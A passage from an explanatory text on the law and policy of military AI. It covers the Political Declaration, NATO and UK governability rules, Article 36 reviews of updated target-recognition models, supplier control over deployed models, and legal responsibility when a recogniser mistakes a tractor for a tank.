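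The United States announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed the Declaration, and others joined later. The Declaration creates no legal obligations. It mentions deactivation only as an example of a suitable response, and does not specify who must order it or how quickly. Its auditing provision covers a state's own defence personnel, so it gives a victim's lawyer no access to the logs.

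NATO's governability principle, which the allies adopted in 2021, is worded much like the Declaration. AI applications must allow for appropriate human interaction, for the detection and avoidance of unintended consequences, and for steps such as disengagement or deactivation when a system behaves in unintended ways. This too is a political commitment, and it does not oblige one ally to warn another that uses the same faulty software. Commanders in a joint operation would need a separate agreement to require such warnings.

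The UK Ministry of Defence has a more detailed policy, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). In it, "must" marks a compulsory requirement for defence staff and "should" marks good practice. But the cover note calls the policy in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", and tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they will. A unit may therefore not yet meet even a "must" requirement. The ministry promised to review the policy at least every two years, so anyone relying on the November 2024 version should check for a newer one.

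By 2025, each major organisation in the ministry had appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. This officer would be a natural recipient for reports like the one about the tractor, if they have the authority to suspend a system or can quickly reach someone who does.

The main US rules for autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, whose replacement was due in September 2026. The Pentagon's office for operational testing issued a manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 people, about half its previous size. The manual remained, but there were fewer people to check whether a corrected weapon was ready to return to service.

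### When an update needs a new legal review

Article 36 covers "new" weapons, and states disagree about when a modified weapon becomes new. Buchan (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that only a material change requires another review, such as modifying software that defends a network so that it attacks the enemy's network. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not require one. Australia's guidance favours reviewing autonomous weapons throughout their life, and the UK has said that any change in a system's use or capability leads to further review.

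A recogniser retrained on pictures of snow would need a review under any of these approaches if it can now trigger strikes on different objects. A supposedly minor update, such as compressing the model to run on a cheaper computer, is harder to classify. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether the change matters, because the old and new versions might each make 50 mistakes on the same 10,000 pictures, but the new version's mistakes might all involve ambulances. Testers should compare the outputs picture by picture and show the lawyers every kind of object that the new version treats differently.

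If a weapon keeps learning during use, its behaviour can change after every review. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, think such weapons almost certainly cannot undergo the testing required before fielding. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (2025) recommends that early uses of machine learning in military aircraft keep the model fixed after training and use it only in defined conditions. Engineers can still improve a fixed model, but only by releasing a new version, which testers and lawyers can examine first.

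The reviewers can approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan's example is an autonomous vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes fighters from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well otherwise. The reviewers could give commanders a checklist of those conditions. For the corrected recogniser, they might allow autonomous strikes in summer but require human approval in snow until testers have enough winter results.

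Article 36 binds only the parties to the Protocol, and Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review their weapons. The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy but denies that customary law requires it. Buchan argues that every state must at least review weapons before fielding them, because all states must respect and ensure respect for the law of armed conflict.

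Decision-support systems are more likely to go without legal review. Buchan considers those that help choose targets, such as Israel's Lavender, to be means of warfare that Article 36 covers. But the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so a lawyer might never review an update that changes which houses a program recommends as targets.

### What a supplier can see and switch off

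A commercial supplier's access depends mainly on where its model runs.

| Where the model runs | What the supplier can usually see | What it can usually change or stop |
|---|---|---|
| On the supplier's own servers | Requests and answers, unless the contract or the design prevents it | It can replace the model or block the account |
| On an isolated military network | Only what the military sends back | Nothing remotely, and military staff install any updates |
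| On a drone without a link | Nothing | Nothing |

An expiring licence or a maintenance connection can give a supplier more control than the table suggests. The force should check for this before it signs the contract, because a screen could otherwise go blank without warning during an attack.

Isolating a model from its supplier keeps targets secret and prevents the company from switching off the system in the middle of an operation. But the people who understand the model best may then not learn that it has mistaken a tractor for a tank. If they discover the fault through another customer, they can only send a warning, which the military may not act on. A model on the supplier's servers is easier to correct, but the supplier may also replace the version the military tested with one it has not tested.

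The contract should therefore require the supplier to report faults found elsewhere, keep old versions available and change nothing without consent. It should also allow engineers with security clearance to examine the logs. *Implementing dependable AI in defence*, a summary of JSP 936 by the law firm Burges Salmon, says that suppliers must show competence and provide assurance for their products, including where the data came from. Such assurance is useful evidence for a legal review, but as Buchan stresses, the buyer can't simply accept the manufacturer's opinion that a weapon is lawful.

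The armed force also needs its own way to switch the model off, and something to use in its place. Without a replacement, commanders will be reluctant to suspend even a model they know is faulty. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes a system design that makes models replaceable.

### Who answers for a failure to stop

The state is responsible when its agents breach the law of armed conflict, even if none of them committed a crime. Suppose headquarters received the report about the tractor but never passed it on, and a second battalion then hit a farmer in the snow. Even if the second commander acted reasonably, the state may still have failed to take feasible precautions, because its own staff had the warning, as was the case at Kunduz.

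A war crime requires more than a breach of the rules on precautions. For an attack on civilians, much depends on what the commander knew and intended. Additional Protocol I requires that the person acted "wilfully". The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, requires that they directed the attack at civilians "intentionally". Drawing on the analysis by Bo and colleagues, the likely positions are:

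| The commander's state of mind | Likely criminal position |
|---|---|
| Meant the drone to hit farmers | Covered by both treaties |
| Was practically certain that it would hit them | Covered by both treaties |
| Knew of a serious risk and accepted it | Probably covered by the Protocol, doubtful under the Rome Statute |
| Carelessly never read the warning | Covered by neither, though national law or military discipline may apply |
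| Could not have foreseen the error | No criminal responsibility |

Most recognition errors belong in the last two rows, so an error alone rarely amounts to a war crime. Unlike the Rome Statute, the Protocol also requires that the attack caused death or injury. For disproportionate attacks, the person must have known that the harm would be excessive, or "clearly excessive" under the Rome Statute.

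A further problem is that an operator who fails to press the abort button may not have acted at all. If an operator recognises the farmer, has ten seconds to stop the drone and deliberately lets it strike, this looks morally much like firing, but it is unsettled whether the two are legally the same. The Protocol requires states to repress serious violations that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to do so. However, the Rome Statute has no general provision on omissions because the states negotiating it could not agree on one. The outcome may therefore depend on which court hears the case and on its national law.

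Command responsibility sets a lower standard of knowledge for the commander, but someone must still have committed a crime. If the operator only made an honest mistake, there is usually no crime for the commander to answer for. Engineers are even harder to prosecute for assisting a crime, because a prosecutor would have to show that they knew their work would assist it and, before the International Criminal Court, that they acted for that purpose.

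Because so few errors are crimes, Bo and colleagues emphasise administrative and safety investigations, which can uncover problems that a criminal inquiry into one operator might miss, such as a bad manual or a report that nobody forwarded. They also report criticism that armed forces too often treat each incident as an isolated, regrettable accident.

A warning also changes the legal position of everyone who reads it. The first tractor strike may have been unforeseeable, but a commander who has read the warning and activates the same version over snowy farmland a week later knows about the risk, and the record that they opened the warning could be evidence against them. Ignoring the conditions set by a legal review could also help to prove knowledge or intent. Some officers may therefore prefer not to open warnings, so the software should block activation of the weapon until the commander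 has confirmed reading them.
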